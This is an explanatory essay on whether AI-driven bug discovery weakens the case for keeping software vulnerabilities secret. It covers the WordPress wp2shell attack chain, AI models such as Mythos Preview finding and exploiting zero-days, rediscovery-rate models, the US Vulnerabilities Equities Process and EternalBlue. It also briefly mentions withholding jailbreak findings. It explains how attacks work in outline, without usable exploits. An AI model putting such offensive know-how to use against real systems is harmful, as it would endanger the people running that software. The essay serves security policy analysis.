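# Whether AI-driven bug discovery weakens the case for withholding vulnerabilities and dangerous findings

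## Software flaws, secrecy and the arrival of AI bug finders

A software vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in a program that lets someone make it do what its owner would not permit, such as hand over another customer's records or run a stranger's commands. Most programming mistakes, such as a misplaced button, are not vulnerabilities because they don't help an intruder. An exploit is a working method of attack that uses a vulnerability, often a short program or a specially built file or web request. The maintainer is the person, project or company responsible for fixing the software. The fix, or patch, is a corrected version of the code, and it protects users only after they install it. A flaw is a zero-day while no fix exists, either because the maintainer does not know of it or because the work is unfinished.

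Anyone who finds a software flaw has to decide whom to tell. Secrecy keeps the flaw from attackers only until one of them finds it independently. For many flaws, that was long an acceptable risk because the search could take a skilled person weeks. AI systems have made the search much easier, and security professionals now disagree about how much that should change the decision.

### One flaw from discovery to repair

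In July 2026 Adam Kues, a researcher at the security company Searchlight Cyber, found a way to take over sites that run WordPress, the publishing software behind about a third of the web. Kues directed an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, and the work took roughly ten hours and about $25 of computing, according to the company's *wp2shell* (2026).

The attack combined two flaws and required neither a password nor a click from any user. WordPress accepts bundles of requests, checks every request in a bundle before carrying any out, and tracks them in parallel lists. UT Austin RSOC's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (2026) explains that a malformed address in the bundle misaligns these lists, so that one request runs under another's permission check. An outsider could use this to reach a part of WordPress that put text into a database query without cleaning it, and so insert database commands.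 The attacker could then create an administrator account and use it to upload and run any code.

Kues reported the chain privately. Two days before the fix came out, Searchlight Cyber warned its own customers and gave them temporary protection. On Friday 17 July, WordPress released the fix and forced it onto affected sites through automatic updates. Searchlight Cyber published a short advisory that day but held back the technical details, hoping to give site owners the weekend to update.

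Attackers started before the full details were published. Anyone who compares the old code with the fixed code can work out the flaw. Wordfence's *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026) dates the first probing to 23:29 UTC on the same evening and the first clear attempt at the database attack to 13 minutes later. Working exploit code circulated over the weekend, and reports of mass attacks followed on 19 July. Searchlight Cyber released Kues's full account on 20 July, once others had reproduced the exploit.

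Users were also quick to update by industry standards. According to figures from the security company Wiz, reported in Expert Insights' *WordPress Force-Pushes Fix For WP2Shell*, 60% of organisations running WordPress had at least one vulnerable copy when the flaws became public, and that share fell to roughly 30% within 24 hours. Those organisations were still exposed, and an update does not remove an intruder who got in before it.

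Until 17 July, the security of most WordPress sites depended on nobody else having run the same $25 search, and after that on how fast their owners installed the fix.

### Keeping, reporting or publishing

Retention means keeping a vulnerability secret from the maintainer in order to use it, and a store of retained flaws is called a stockpile. Intelligence and police agencies retain flaws to get into the phones and networks of people they watch, and criminals do it to steal. Brokers buy flaws to resell to these users. According to Searchlight Cyber, they pay orders of magnitude more than the $25 that the WordPress discovery cost. The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to retain or disclose a flaw it knows about.

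Coordinated disclosure means telling the maintainer about a flaw privately and publishing after a fix or a deadline. The disclosure window is the time between the private report and the planned publication. An embargo is an agreement among several parties who know of the flaw to say nothing until a set date. Most professional researchers and large software companies use coordinated disclosure, and many companies pay outsiders a bounty for each valid report. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) counts about 7,200 outside people and teams credited with at least one vulnerability in 2024.

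Full disclosure means publishing a vulnerability immediately, whether or not a fix exists. Some independent researchers do this on principle, because they believe users should know what they are exposed to. Others do it after a maintainer has ignored them.

Rediscovery, also called a bug collision, occurs when someone independently finds a vulnerability that someone else already knows about. The rediscovery rate is the share of known vulnerabilities that someone else finds within a stated time. In one case earlier in 2026, Searchlight Cyber used AI models to find several critical flaws in cPanel, a program for managing web servers, then learned that attackers had been using one of them for two months.

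A government that keeps a flaw secret leaves its own public exposed to anyone else who finds it. Coordinated disclosure protects users only if no attacker finds the flaw before the fix arrives. Full disclosure is easiest to defend when attackers probably know about the flaw already, because they learn little from publication and everyone else is warned.

### Where the ninety days came from

Project Zero is a Google team that looks for zero-days in widely used products, including Google's own. For over a decade before the team existed, its researchers had let vendors choose when to publish. According to Google Project Zero (2019), many fixes took more than six months, and some never came. The team's policy instead set a fixed deadline, which gave vendors a reason to hurry. (The team uses "coordinated disclosure" only for the older practice, but in the broader sense used above, its own policy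 is coordinated disclosure with a deadline.)

Delay mattered because others could discover the same flaw. Google Project Zero argued that nobody would need to rush if only the vendor and the reporter knew of a flaw, but the team had growing evidence that attackers were finding or buying many of the same flaws. Google (2015) made the point more strongly when it extended Project Zero's 90-day deadline to the rest of the company, writing that advanced attackers often already had the new flaws found in prominent targets.

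Google called its 90-day deadline a "middle-of-the-road" choice, between the 45 days allowed by CERT, which coordinates vulnerability reports, and the 120 days allowed by the Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers and passes them to vendors. Google also had evidence that vendors could meet the deadline, because they had fixed 85% of 154 Project Zero bugs within 90 days. It published no comparable figure for how soon attackers found the same bugs, so it based the deadline on measured repair times and a general impression of rediscovery by attackers.

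Under Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, if a vendor ships a fix within 90 days, Project Zero publishes the details 30 days after the fix, so a fix on day 47 leads to publication on day 77. The deadline is sensitive to what attackers know. If they are already using the flaw, the vendor has seven days instead of 90.

Google Project Zero has had to defend publishing flaws that still have no fix. Its reports usually cover one flaw in a chain, so an attacker must do substantial further work to build a usable exploit. Anyone able to do that work could generally find another flaw or use one that a vendor had recently fixed. Few flaws reach the disclosure deadline unfixed; by July 2025, 95 of 2,131 had done so. The defence is plausible for the period it describes, but it assumes that turning a report into an attack takes substantial work. Some deadlines are also getting shorter. Anthropic's *Coordinated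 vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* replaces the 90-day deadline with 30 days for severe flaws and 45 for others, starting with flaws the company reports from 1 January 2027.

### AI systems as bug finders

The first public success, a small one, came in early October 2024, when Big Sleep, an AI agent built by Project Zero and Google DeepMind, found an exploitable flaw in SQLite, a widely used database engine. The developers fixed it the same day, before the faulty code reached an official release. Google Project Zero (2024) had given the agent recent changes to SQLite's code and asked it to look for related mistakes that remained. The team then tried fuzzing, an older technique that feeds a program vast numbers of semi-random inputs and watches for crashes, but it did not find the flaw in 150 hours of processor time. The team still thought that a fuzzer built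 for the target would probably do at least as well as the AI. According to Google's *A summer of security*, Big Sleep followed a lead from Google's threat analysts in 2025 and found another SQLite flaw, one that until then only attackers had known about.

The scale changed on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe putting a program and its source code in a container with no internet connection and asking the model, in a paragraph of instructions, to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where it might fail and ran the program to test the guess. It then either produced a bug report with a demonstration exploit or reported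 that there was no bug. Another copy of the model checked whether each bug report was real and important. Copies of one model tend to find the same bugs, so the researchers pointed each copy at a different file, partly to reduce the chance of finding the same bug hundreds of times.

One result was a flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a strong reputation for security. A remote attacker could crash a machine by sending a network message with an out-of-range position number that satisfied two conditions meant to be mutually exclusive. The flaw had been in the code for 27 years, so anyone judging by its history would have put the chance of rediscovery close to zero. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and also produced several dozen other findings.

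The model was also far better than its predecessor at writing exploits. Claude Opus 4.6 had produced working exploits for flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine only twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181. These exploits targeted one component and were well short of complete attacks on a user's computer, but they weaken the old assumption that most attackers would still need to do a lot of work to exploit a bug after reading a published report.

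Anthropic kept the model from general release to give defenders a head start, and supplied it to selected organisations through Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names twelve launch partners, including Anthropic itself, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations got access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits. On 2 June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, in fields such as power, water and health care. By then, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the first partners had found over 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity.

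OpenAI followed on 22 June with Patch the Planet, a programme for open-source software, whose code anyone can read and whose maintainers are often few and unpaid. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a partnership with the security firm Trail of Bits, whose engineers search for flaws with OpenAI's models, check every finding by hand before sending it to a maintainer, and help write the fix. Early participants included Python, the Go language and cURL, a tool for transferring data. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* reports 64 proposed code changes across 19 projects in the first week, 37 of which maintainers had accepted. The firm's engineers concluded that finding bugs had become the easy part, and that the work now lay in confirming them, judging their severity and getting them fixed.

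According to Anthropic's (2026) dashboard, the company had reported 5,087 findings to 680 open-source projects by 2 November 2026 and knew of fixes for 629, about one in eight. The gap overstates the backlog somewhat, because 3,225 of the reports were sent without outside review and may include false alarms. Many real flaws are still unfixed, however, and at least one AI system has already found each of them.

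The number of publicly recorded vulnerabilities has also grown. A CVE is an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Most CVEs have a severity score out of ten, with "high" starting at 7 and "critical" at 9. The research group Epoch AI counted the high and critical CVEs from 21 notable organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and Linux. Before the Mythos Preview announcement, the highest monthly count was about 490. The count reached about 1,550 in June 2026 and 2,500 in July.

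The wider catalogue shows a similar rise. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), which covers every reporting organisation, lists 7,995 high and critical entries for November 2026, nearly five times the 2025 average of about 1,630 a month. The average is a fairer baseline than November 2025, which had 1,245 entries and was the quietest month of that year.

Cheaper discovery almost certainly explains some of this increase, though Epoch AI notes that more people may also be looking. The entries are dated by publication, which can come months after discovery, and they omit flaws that finders have kept secret. They also don't measure rediscovery. If the software contains enough flaws, two teams can each find five times as many as before without finding any of the same ones.

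### The dispute over withholding

By May 2026, people who handle embargoes shared this worry. A poster on a mailing list at Openwall (2026), a site that open-source security teams use, asked whether shorter embargoes would reduce the risk of "parallel rediscovery" through public AI services. The general question is whether cheap AI bug finding weakens the case for withholding a flaw and, if so, what the finder should do instead.

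Some argue that governments should still keep some flaws secret for their own use, as long as others are unlikely to find them soon. Others would keep private reporting but shorten the time before publication. A more radical view is that a flaw found by AI should be treated as already public, because anyone with a similar model can find it too. Opponents of this view reply that secrecy before a fix now matters more, because AI also helps attackers turn a published flaw into a working exploit.

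AI companies and outside evaluators must also decide whether to withhold what they find when testing models, such as a jailbreak (an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent) or evidence that a model can do something that could cause serious harm. The prospect of rediscovery weakens the case for withholding a finding only if others are likely to find the same thing soon. A dangerous capability, unlike a flaw in WordPress, may also have no fix to wait for before publishing.

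## How the chance of rediscovery enters the decision to withhold

The risk of withholding a flaw depends on the rate of rediscovery and on how long the flaw has to stay secret. Mosk notes that theoretical work on disclosure treats the chance of discovery as an assumed parameter. A few researchers tried to measure this chance before AI systems became good at finding flaws, and their estimates are still the baseline for judging how much has changed.

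### A constant rate of rediscovery

The simplest model supposes that outsiders find a given flaw at a constant rate, λ (lambda). If λ is 0.01 per day, then on any day when the flaw is still secret there is about a 1% chance that someone will find it. The flaw's age makes no difference. The chance that it is still secret shrinks by the same proportion every day, and after T days it is e^(−λT), where e is about 2.718. The chance that someone has found the flaw by then is therefore

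1 − e^(−λT).

The same relation converts a published statistic into a rate. If others find share p of flaws within time t, then λ = −ln(1 − p)/t, where ln is the natural logarithm.

The chance of rediscovery leaves out how long users are in danger. An attacker who finds a flaw on day 5 of a 90-day embargo has 85 days to use it, and one who finds it on day 85 has five. A better measure is the expected number of exposed days, meaning days on which an outsider knows of a flaw that has no fix. On day t, the chance that somebody knows is 1 − e^(−λt). Adding up these chances from the start to day T gives

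T − (1 − e^(−λT))/λ.

When rediscovery is unlikely, the expected number of exposed days is close to λT²/2. Doubling the wait roughly quadruples this number, because outsiders have twice as long to find the flaw and those who find it have, on average, twice as long to use it.

If a share h of finders are hostile and the rest are harmless, replacing λ with hλ in both formulas counts only the dangerous discoveries. A friendly finder who reports the flaw during an embargo changes little, because the maintainer already knows about it. But if an intelligence agency is keeping the flaw secret from the maintainer, a friendly report leads to a fix, which makes the flaw useless to the agency. The agency's chance of losing its secret therefore depends on the full rate λ, even though the danger to the public depends on hλ.

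### Estimates from before AI

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study for the US research institute RAND Corporation, draws on records that outsiders rarely see. They come from a private group that finds flaws and writes exploits for them, and they cover 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016. For each exploit, Ablon and Bogart looked for signs that somebody else had made the underlying flaw public, either with a security patch or in a mailing list, blog or book.

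They then modelled an organisation that removes publicly known exploits from its stockpile once a year. They divided the 14 years into one-year intervals and calculated what share of the remaining exploits became public in each. The median was 5.76%. With 90-day intervals it was 0.87%, and over all 14 years about 40% of the exploits became public.

Ablon and Bogart also estimated that an exploit lasts 6.9 years on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.4 to 8.8 years. At a constant rate, that means a 13.5% chance of discovery each year, more than twice the annual figure of 5.76%. The life estimate comes from 127 exploits with known discovery dates, all of them either still secret or made public by others. It leaves out exploits that stopped working because developers happened to rewrite the code, whereas the 5.76% comes from a larger set that includes them. The annual share also varied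 widely, with a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points, and the 5.76% is a median, which gives little weight to the worst years. In the model, the chance of rediscovery within two years is 11% using the annual figure and 25% using the average life, so the annual figure is more favorable to secrecy.

In a Harvard study, *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) instead counted how often two different parties reported the same flaw to a maintainer. They used records for the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the Android phone system and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and kept mainly flaws of high or critical severity. Of 2,679 flaws, 340 (12.7%) had at least one duplicate report. The share was 10.8% for Chrome, 14.0% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. OpenSSL had only two duplicates among 57 flaws, but its records were poor. The records list only one finder for Heartbleed,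 a notorious flaw that a Google researcher and a Finnish security firm found within days of each other.

The first version of the Harvard paper gave a higher figure, which The Hill's *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought* reported as 15% to 20% within a year. Herr and Schneier (2017) explained in *What You See Is What You Get* that this figure was wrong because many of the Chrome duplicates came from Google's automated testing system or from one person reporting the same flaw twice. They also withdrew a claim about the US National Security Agency's stock of flaws, since nobody outside government knows what kinds of flaws the agency holds. The 12.7% figure comes from the October 2017 revision.

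The corrected figure probably still understates how often others would rediscover a flaw during a full year of secrecy. It covers only what they found and reported while the maintainer was working on the fix. The count for each flaw stops at about the time the fix comes out, because people have little reason to report a flaw that is already public.

The Harvard and RAND figures differ mainly because the researchers studied different flaws and counted different events. Herr and colleagues studied flaws in popular programs that many people were searching, often for a bounty, and counted any flaw that two parties reported independently. Ablon and Bogart studied flaws that a skilled group had turned into exploits, and counted only those that later became public. Ablon and Bogart suggest that such groups may look for different flaws than public researchers do, and use different techniques. Fuzzing,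 for instance, often finds different flaws than an expert finds by reading code. An agency deciding which flaws to keep secret is closer to the RAND case, while a browser maker planning an embargo is closer to the Harvard one.

Neither study could count attackers who found a flaw and kept quiet. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* pointed out that critics of government secrecy worry most about rediscovery by adversaries who also work in secret.

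### What a faster rate changes

The table shows what happens if rediscovery becomes much more common. The slow rate is RAND's 5.7% a year. At the hypothetical fast rate, others find a third of flaws within 90 days, which is close to a 2026 figure for Samba, a file-sharing program. This makes λ about 28 times as high. The table assumes that every finder is hostile and can use the flaw immediately.

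| Time without a fix | Chance of rediscovery, slow rate | Exposed days, slow rate | Chance of rediscovery, fast rate | Exposed days, fast rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0.5% | 0.1 | 13% | 2 |
| 90 days | 1.4% | 0.6 | 33% | 16 |
| 1 year | 5.7% | 10 | 81% | 186 |
| 2 years | 11% | 41 | 96% | 516 |

The faster rate weakens the case for long retention most. An agency that keeps a flaw for two years will probably remain the only one that knows of it at the slow rate, but at the fast rate someone else will almost certainly find it too, and the public will be exposed for well over half that time. The faster rate also makes a 90-day embargo riskier, but it adds about 15 days of exposure, compared with 475 for two years of retention.

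These are worst-case numbers. If only one finder in ten is hostile, the fast rate gives about 1.8 exposed days in a 90-day embargo instead of 16. Attackers may also need time to turn a flaw into an exploit, which took a median of 22 days in the records that Ablon and Bogart studied. If every attacker needed that long, the 16 exposed days would fall to about nine. This delay is probably shrinking, given how many working exploits Mythos Preview wrote when Carlini and colleagues tested it.

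A higher rate also shortens the best disclosure window. Each extra day before a fix adds 1 − e^(−λT) exposed days, which is the chance that an outsider already knows. The extra day may also help by giving the maintainer longer to test the repair. If, for illustration, a day of testing is worth a tenth of an exposed day, waiting makes sense until the chance that an outsider knows reaches 10%. That takes about 655 days at the slow rate and 23 at the fast one. Under these assumptions, the best window is inversely proportional to λ, although a shorter deadline helps only if the maintainer can meet it.

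Fast rediscovery does not by itself favour publishing a flaw at once. Suppose the maintainer needs 90 days to produce a fix whatever happens, and attackers can use a published flaw immediately. Publishing at once then gives 90 exposed days, compared with 16 under the embargo. Even if others found 99% of flaws within 90 days, the embargo would give about 71 exposed days. The embargo total stays below 90 however high λ is, because attackers who have to find the flaw themselves need some time to do so.

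Counting days also understates the harm of publication, because publication informs every attacker at once, while a secret discovery may help only one group. Mosk cites earlier research finding that attacks on a flaw could increase by several orders of magnitude after disclosure.

Publishing before a fix is therefore better than withholding only if it speeds up the repair or lets users protect themselves, for example by switching off the faulty feature. If a faster repair is the only benefit, the fix has to arrive within about 16 days at the fast rate and in less than a day at the slow rate.

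Ozment's *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* reviews some evidence that publication makes vendors hurry. An empirical study by Arora and colleagues found that immediate publication led vendors to release fixes sooner and made them more likely to release one at all, but also increased attacks. In a separate theoretical model, Arora and colleagues concluded that neither immediate publication nor permanent secrecy was best for society, and that vendors were too slow without a deadline. Ozment objected that they had not weighed the cost of early disclosure against the risk that attackers would rediscover the flaw.

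### Whether reporting flaws helps at all

The comparison so far assumes that a fix is worth having. Rescorla challenged that assumption in the mid-2000s in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, pointing out that even a private report has a downside. When the fix comes out, attackers learn about the flaw, and many users take weeks or months to install the update. If nobody else was ever going to find the flaw, saying nothing would have been safer.

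Rescorla set this out as a choice between two gambles. Let C_pub be the damage that attackers do after a flaw becomes public, and C_priv the damage they do before that, while only they know about it. Reporting the flaw costs C_pub for certain. Staying silent costs nothing if nobody rediscovers the flaw, and C_priv + C_pub if attackers do. With p as the chance of rediscovery, reporting reduces the expected damage only if

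p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub.

To be generous to the case for reporting, Rescorla treated every rediscovery as hostile.

The decision then depends on p, the chance of rediscovery. Over two years at the slow rate, p is 11%, so reporting is better only if attackers do about eight times as much damage in secret as they do after publication. At the fast rate, p is 96%, and reporting is better even if the secret damage is only 4% of the public damage. Rapid rediscovery therefore removes most of the case for withholding a flaw that one doesn't plan to use.

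Even if attackers were certain to find a flaw eventually, withholding it would delay the damage, and economists usually count a future loss as smaller than a present one. Rescorla used an average of 48.6 months to discovery and discount rates of 3% to 12% a year. With those figures, reporting was worthwhile only if discovery by attackers was at least 12% to 52% more harmful than discovery by friendly researchers. At the fast discovery rate, the same formula gives only 2% to 8%, because the delay is much shorter.

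Rescorla had no direct measurement of p and tried to infer it from the supply of flaws. If finding and fixing flaws used up the supply, people should have found fewer in a given program as it aged. A study of 1,391 flaws in a public database found little sign of this, with no clear decline in the rate of discovery for Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 or Red Hat Linux 7.0. Even an analysis biased towards finding a decline suggested that half of the flaws would take about two and a half years to discover. Rescorla concluded that the supply might be practically endless, in which case two searchers would rarely find the same flaw.

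Ozment replied in 2005 with a direct count. Microsoft credited outside finders for 182 flaws in its security bulletins from 2002 to 2004. Ozment used the finders' published reports and emails with them to confirm that at least two finders had independently reported the same flaw in 14 cases, or 7.7%. All of these rediscoveries happened before Microsoft released its fix, and there were probably others that Microsoft did not record.

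Ozment also questioned the claim that the supply of flaws does not shrink. Ozment used the version history of OpenBSD 2.2 to date 39 flaws more accurately than the database did. Two of ten statistical models fitted the data acceptably, and both suggested that the supply was shrinking, though Ozment acknowledged that other models might fit without showing a decline. A later study by Ozment and Schechter, using more data, still found a decline, but it was slower and started later.

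The Microsoft count is the stronger evidence because it does not depend on guessing how many flaws remain. It shows that rediscovery was too common to ignore, but does not refute Rescorla's whole argument. With p at 7.7%, reporting would reduce total damage only if attackers did 12 times as much harm in secret as in public. The true p over a flaw's whole life would be higher, but nobody had measured it.

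Rescorla's inference also relied on searchers finding flaws in random order. Ozment gave several reasons why they might not. For instance, they use similar tools, and when they learn of a new type of flaw, many look for other examples at the same time. AI could increase this overlap, because copies of Mythos Preview tend to find the same bugs. People using the same model could keep finding the same few flaws even in a program that contains an enormous number of them.

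### Easy and hard flaws

Rescorla recognised that the random-order assumption was probably too simple. Some flaws may be so obvious that several people find them, while most of the rest stay hidden. In that case, even an accurate average rate is misleading.

The Harvard figures for Android are consistent with a mixture like this. Within a month of the first report, other people had reported 13.9% of the flaws again. At a constant rate, that share would have risen to 36% after three months and 83% after a year, but it rose only to 20.2% and 21.9%. One explanation is that people found the easy flaws quickly and mostly hard ones remained. Another is that the count stopped when the fixes came out, and the data cannot separate the two.

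Some evidence also suggests that the most severe flaws are rediscovered less often. Bugcrowd, which runs bounty programmes, gave Herr and colleagues figures showing a rediscovery rate of 16.9% for its most severe flaws, and 28.1% and 25.8% for the next two levels. An organisation that applied the overall average to its most serious flaws would therefore somewhat overestimate their chance of rediscovery.

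When some flaws are easier to find than others, the overall chance of rediscovery over long periods can be much lower than if all were equally easy to find. Suppose half of all flaws are easy, with a 60% chance of rediscovery in 90 days, and the other half are hard, with a 6.7% chance. The average is still a third, as in the fast case above. After two years, others have found nearly all of the easy flaws but only 43% of the hard ones. The overall chance is 71%, compared with 96% when every flaw is equally easy to find.

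For a 90-day embargo, the average number of exposed days rises only from 16 to 17. But that 17 is the average of 31 days for an easy flaw and three for a hard one. A maintainer who could tell them apart would rush to fix the easy flaw and could take more care over the hard one.

It is difficult to tell which flaws others are likely to find. Ablon and Bogart tested whether the type of flaw, the platform, the type of exploit or public access to the source code predicted how long an exploit would last. None had a statistically significant effect, though the sample was too small to rule one out. How someone found a flaw may be a better clue, because a flaw that turned up in a cheap run of a widely available AI model is more likely to be easy for others to find.

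The longer a flaw goes without being rediscovered, the more likely it is to be hard to find. In the half-and-half example, if nobody else has found a flaw after 90 days, there is a 70% chance that it is a hard one, and its chance of rediscovery in the next 90 days drops from 33% to 23%. But in practice, the person withholding it cannot be sure that nobody has found it, because a hostile finder would not report it.

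A flaw's long survival also shows only that it was hard to find with the tools people were using. The OpenBSD flaw was 27 years old when Mythos Preview found it.

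## The view that governments should keep some flaws for their own use

Intelligence agencies rely on slow rediscovery more than anyone else who withholds flaws, because they may keep a flaw secret for years. Supporters of keeping flaws accept that it leaves the public exposed to anyone else who finds them, but argue that the intelligence can be worth this risk and that rivals are unlikely to find the same flaws.

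### The case for retention

Rob Joyce, then White House cybersecurity coordinator, made the official case for keeping some flaws secret in *Improving and Making the Vulnerability Equities Process Transparent is the Right Thing* (2017). Joyce wrote that agencies use exploits to identify attackers, collect evidence of crimes and respond to adversaries, and that without exploits they might never notice some of the most capable attackers. Joyce called the immediate disclosure of every flaw "tantamount to unilateral disarmament", because criminals and hostile states would go on finding and using their own.

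Dave Aitel, a specialist in offensive security, and Matt Tait, who had worked for the British intelligence agency GCHQ, made a fuller version of the argument in *Everything You Know About the Vulnerability Equities Process Is Wrong* (2016). They pointed out that police often need a zero-day to open a locked iPhone, read encrypted messages or locate someone who uses an anonymity network. Spies use hacking in place of operations that once put people in danger, such as planting a wiretap in a foreign country. Aitel and Tait expected that a government without zero-days would fall back on riskier methods, or on mass collection that includes innocent people's private data.

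They also complained that rules forcing US agencies to disclose flaws would put those agencies at a disadvantage, because Russia, China, Iran and North Korea would never accept similar limits. RAND's *It's Time for the International Community to Get Serious About Vulnerability Equities* (2017) agreed that several countries were probably keeping and using zero-days without a proper process for weighing the risks, but concluded that those countries should adopt one.

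How strong this complaint is depends on how many of the same flaws the two sides hold. If there is almost no overlap, US disclosure takes nothing away from Russia or China, and keeping the flaws secret exposes the public to very little danger from them. If the overlap is large, disclosure also deprives the rival of flaws it could use, and secrecy leaves Americans open to attack through flaws their own government could have had fixed.

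Intelligence officials call a flaw NOBUS, short for "nobody but us", when they believe only their own side can find or use it. Aitel and Tait wrote that experts saw no clear evidence of overlap between US zero-days and those that Russia and China use. Joyce likewise thought it unlikely that US disclosures would close the holes that adversaries exploit. But both sides keep their flaws secret, so the lack of evidence is a poor guide to the true overlap. Joyce's reason was that the government could not see what its adversaries were finding, which supports uncertainty more than a low estimate. In a debate that The CyberWire's *The Vulnerabilities Equity Program* covered, Aitel himself complained that nobody had asked how far the two sides' bugs overlapped.

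Disclosure also has drawbacks that don't depend on overlap. A careful target may keep recordings of its network traffic. Once a fix reveals the flaw, the target can search those recordings for signs of an attack and trace the spying software the attacker installed. Aitel added that flaws tend to cluster, so reporting a poor one can draw attention to a much better one in the same part of a program.

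Some reformers have proposed that agencies use each flaw for a short time and then report it. Aitel and Tait called this "a mindbogglingly terrible idea". By their estimate, an agency needs about two years to make full use of a flaw, and very few people can turn one into an exploit that works reliably against modern defences. A short limit would therefore expire before the agency had got enough use from the exploit to justify the work of developing it.

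They accepted that an agency should usually report a flaw it will not use, or one in software that is common in the United States but rare among its adversaries. An agency might also report a flaw because it suspects someone has stolen the exploit or has caught an enemy using the flaw.

Just Security's *The Vulnerability Equities Process Should Consider More than Intelligence Community Needs* objected that Aitel and Tait had judged the process mainly by the harm it does to intelligence work, when its purpose is to also consider other interests. Those interests include the security of everyone who runs the same software.

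### How the US government decides

The government created the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) in 2010 and kept it secret until 2014, when reporters asked whether the National Security Agency (NSA) had known about the Heartbleed flaw. The agency denied that it had. Michael Daniel, who advised President Obama on cybersecurity, later said that the NSA alone had reviewed the flaws it held between 2010 and 2013. The journalist Kim Zetter gives this account in Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*.

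An agency that learns of a zero-day sends a description to the VEP's secretariat and recommends disclosing or withholding the flaw. The secretariat has one business day to tell the other agencies, and they have five days to say how either choice would affect their work. If they disagree, a review board votes. The board includes the NSA, the CIA, US Cyber Command and the departments of Justice, Homeland Security, State and Energy, but no one from outside government.

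Once the board decides to disclose a flaw, the agency that found it has seven business days to report it. If the board decides to withhold the flaw, it reviews that decision every year. When an agency learns that criminals or a foreign adversary are exploiting the flaw, the board has one business day to decide whether to disclose it. The board can also choose a middle course, such as warning selected organisations or limiting how agencies may use the flaw.

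*Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), the charter now in force, favours disclosure unless the government has a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw. The review board weighs four sets of interests: defence, intelligence and police operations, relations with industry, and relations with other countries. For defence, it considers how widely people use the product, how much damage an attack could do, whether users would get a fix, and how likely hostile actors are to discover the flaw or learn of it some other way. For operations, it considers whether an agency could get the same result by other means.

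The chance of rediscovery is therefore one factor among many, and the charter does not say how high it must be before the board has to disclose a flaw. Aitel and Tait asked how great the risk of discovery by an adversary had to be before it outweighed a flaw's value, and doubted that the board could answer. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who had worked at Microsoft, told Zetter that even a software company struggles to estimate the danger of its own flaws, because it does not know how many medical devices or banking machines contain its code.

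Agencies need not submit a flaw to the board if they bought it under a non-disclosure agreement or received it from a foreign government under a memorandum of understanding, although they must tell the board's chair about it. Given the risk of rediscovery, the exemption for purchases is hard to defend, because somebody else is especially likely to know about these flaws. According to Zetter, a seller would ask for such an agreement in order to sell the same flaw to other customers.

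The published results fit on one page. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* reports 39 disclosures for fiscal year 2023, of which 29 were new submissions and 10 were flaws the board had considered in earlier years. The intelligence agencies don't record how many of the 39 the vendors then fixed.

Officials have said in the past that they disclose more than 90% of the flaws they review. If that held for new submissions in 2023, the board would have kept at most three alongside the 29 it disclosed. But the government has not published the number it kept that year, and this estimate leaves out the exempt flaws. The ten reconsidered flaws might have been more informative if the government had explained why the board released them. If the board did so because other people had started to exploit them, they would be rare direct evidence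 of how often outsiders find the flaws that the government keeps.

The NSA sometimes discloses valuable flaws. In 2020 it told Microsoft about CVE-2020-0601, a severe flaw in Windows, instead of exploiting it. The agency won praise for this, according to OODA Loop's *Flaws in the U.S. Vulnerabilities Equities Process*, which was more sceptical about the process as a whole. Apart from the duty to report to Congress, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process is a policy rather than a law, so a president can change it to favour keeping flaws secret. Jason Healey, a Columbia University researcher who once worked on cybersecurity strategy for the government, told Zetter that the Trump administration could easily make secrecy the default.

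### The theft of EternalBlue

Critics of retention usually point to EternalBlue, an NSA exploit for a flaw in Windows file sharing. The agency had kept the flaw secret for years. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing NSA hacking tools, some apparently from 2013. Techdirt's *Why The NSA's Vulnerability Equities Process Is A Joke* (2016) asked why the NSA had not warned the developers if it knew that someone else had its exploits.

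Microsoft fixed the EternalBlue flaw in March 2017, and the Shadow Brokers published the exploit in April. In May the exploit helped the WannaCry ransomware spread between unpatched computers, disrupting hospitals in Britain and businesses around the world. NotPetya, an even more destructive program, used it in June. Flashpoint (2017), a security company, singled out both attacks for their damage and speed. The government came under growing pressure to explain how it chose which flaws to keep, and it published the new charter that November. The Washington Times (2017) linked that decision to the loss of classified tools and the attacks that followed.

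Defenders of retention can point out that a fix was available two months before WannaCry and that the victims were organisations that had not installed it. But an earlier report from the NSA would have given them years to update instead of weeks. Aitel and Tait took the first leak, in 2016, as a reason for an agency to keep many flaws, because it needs plenty of spare exploits if it may suddenly lose its tools. This makes sense for the agency, but a thief could also steal more from a larger store.

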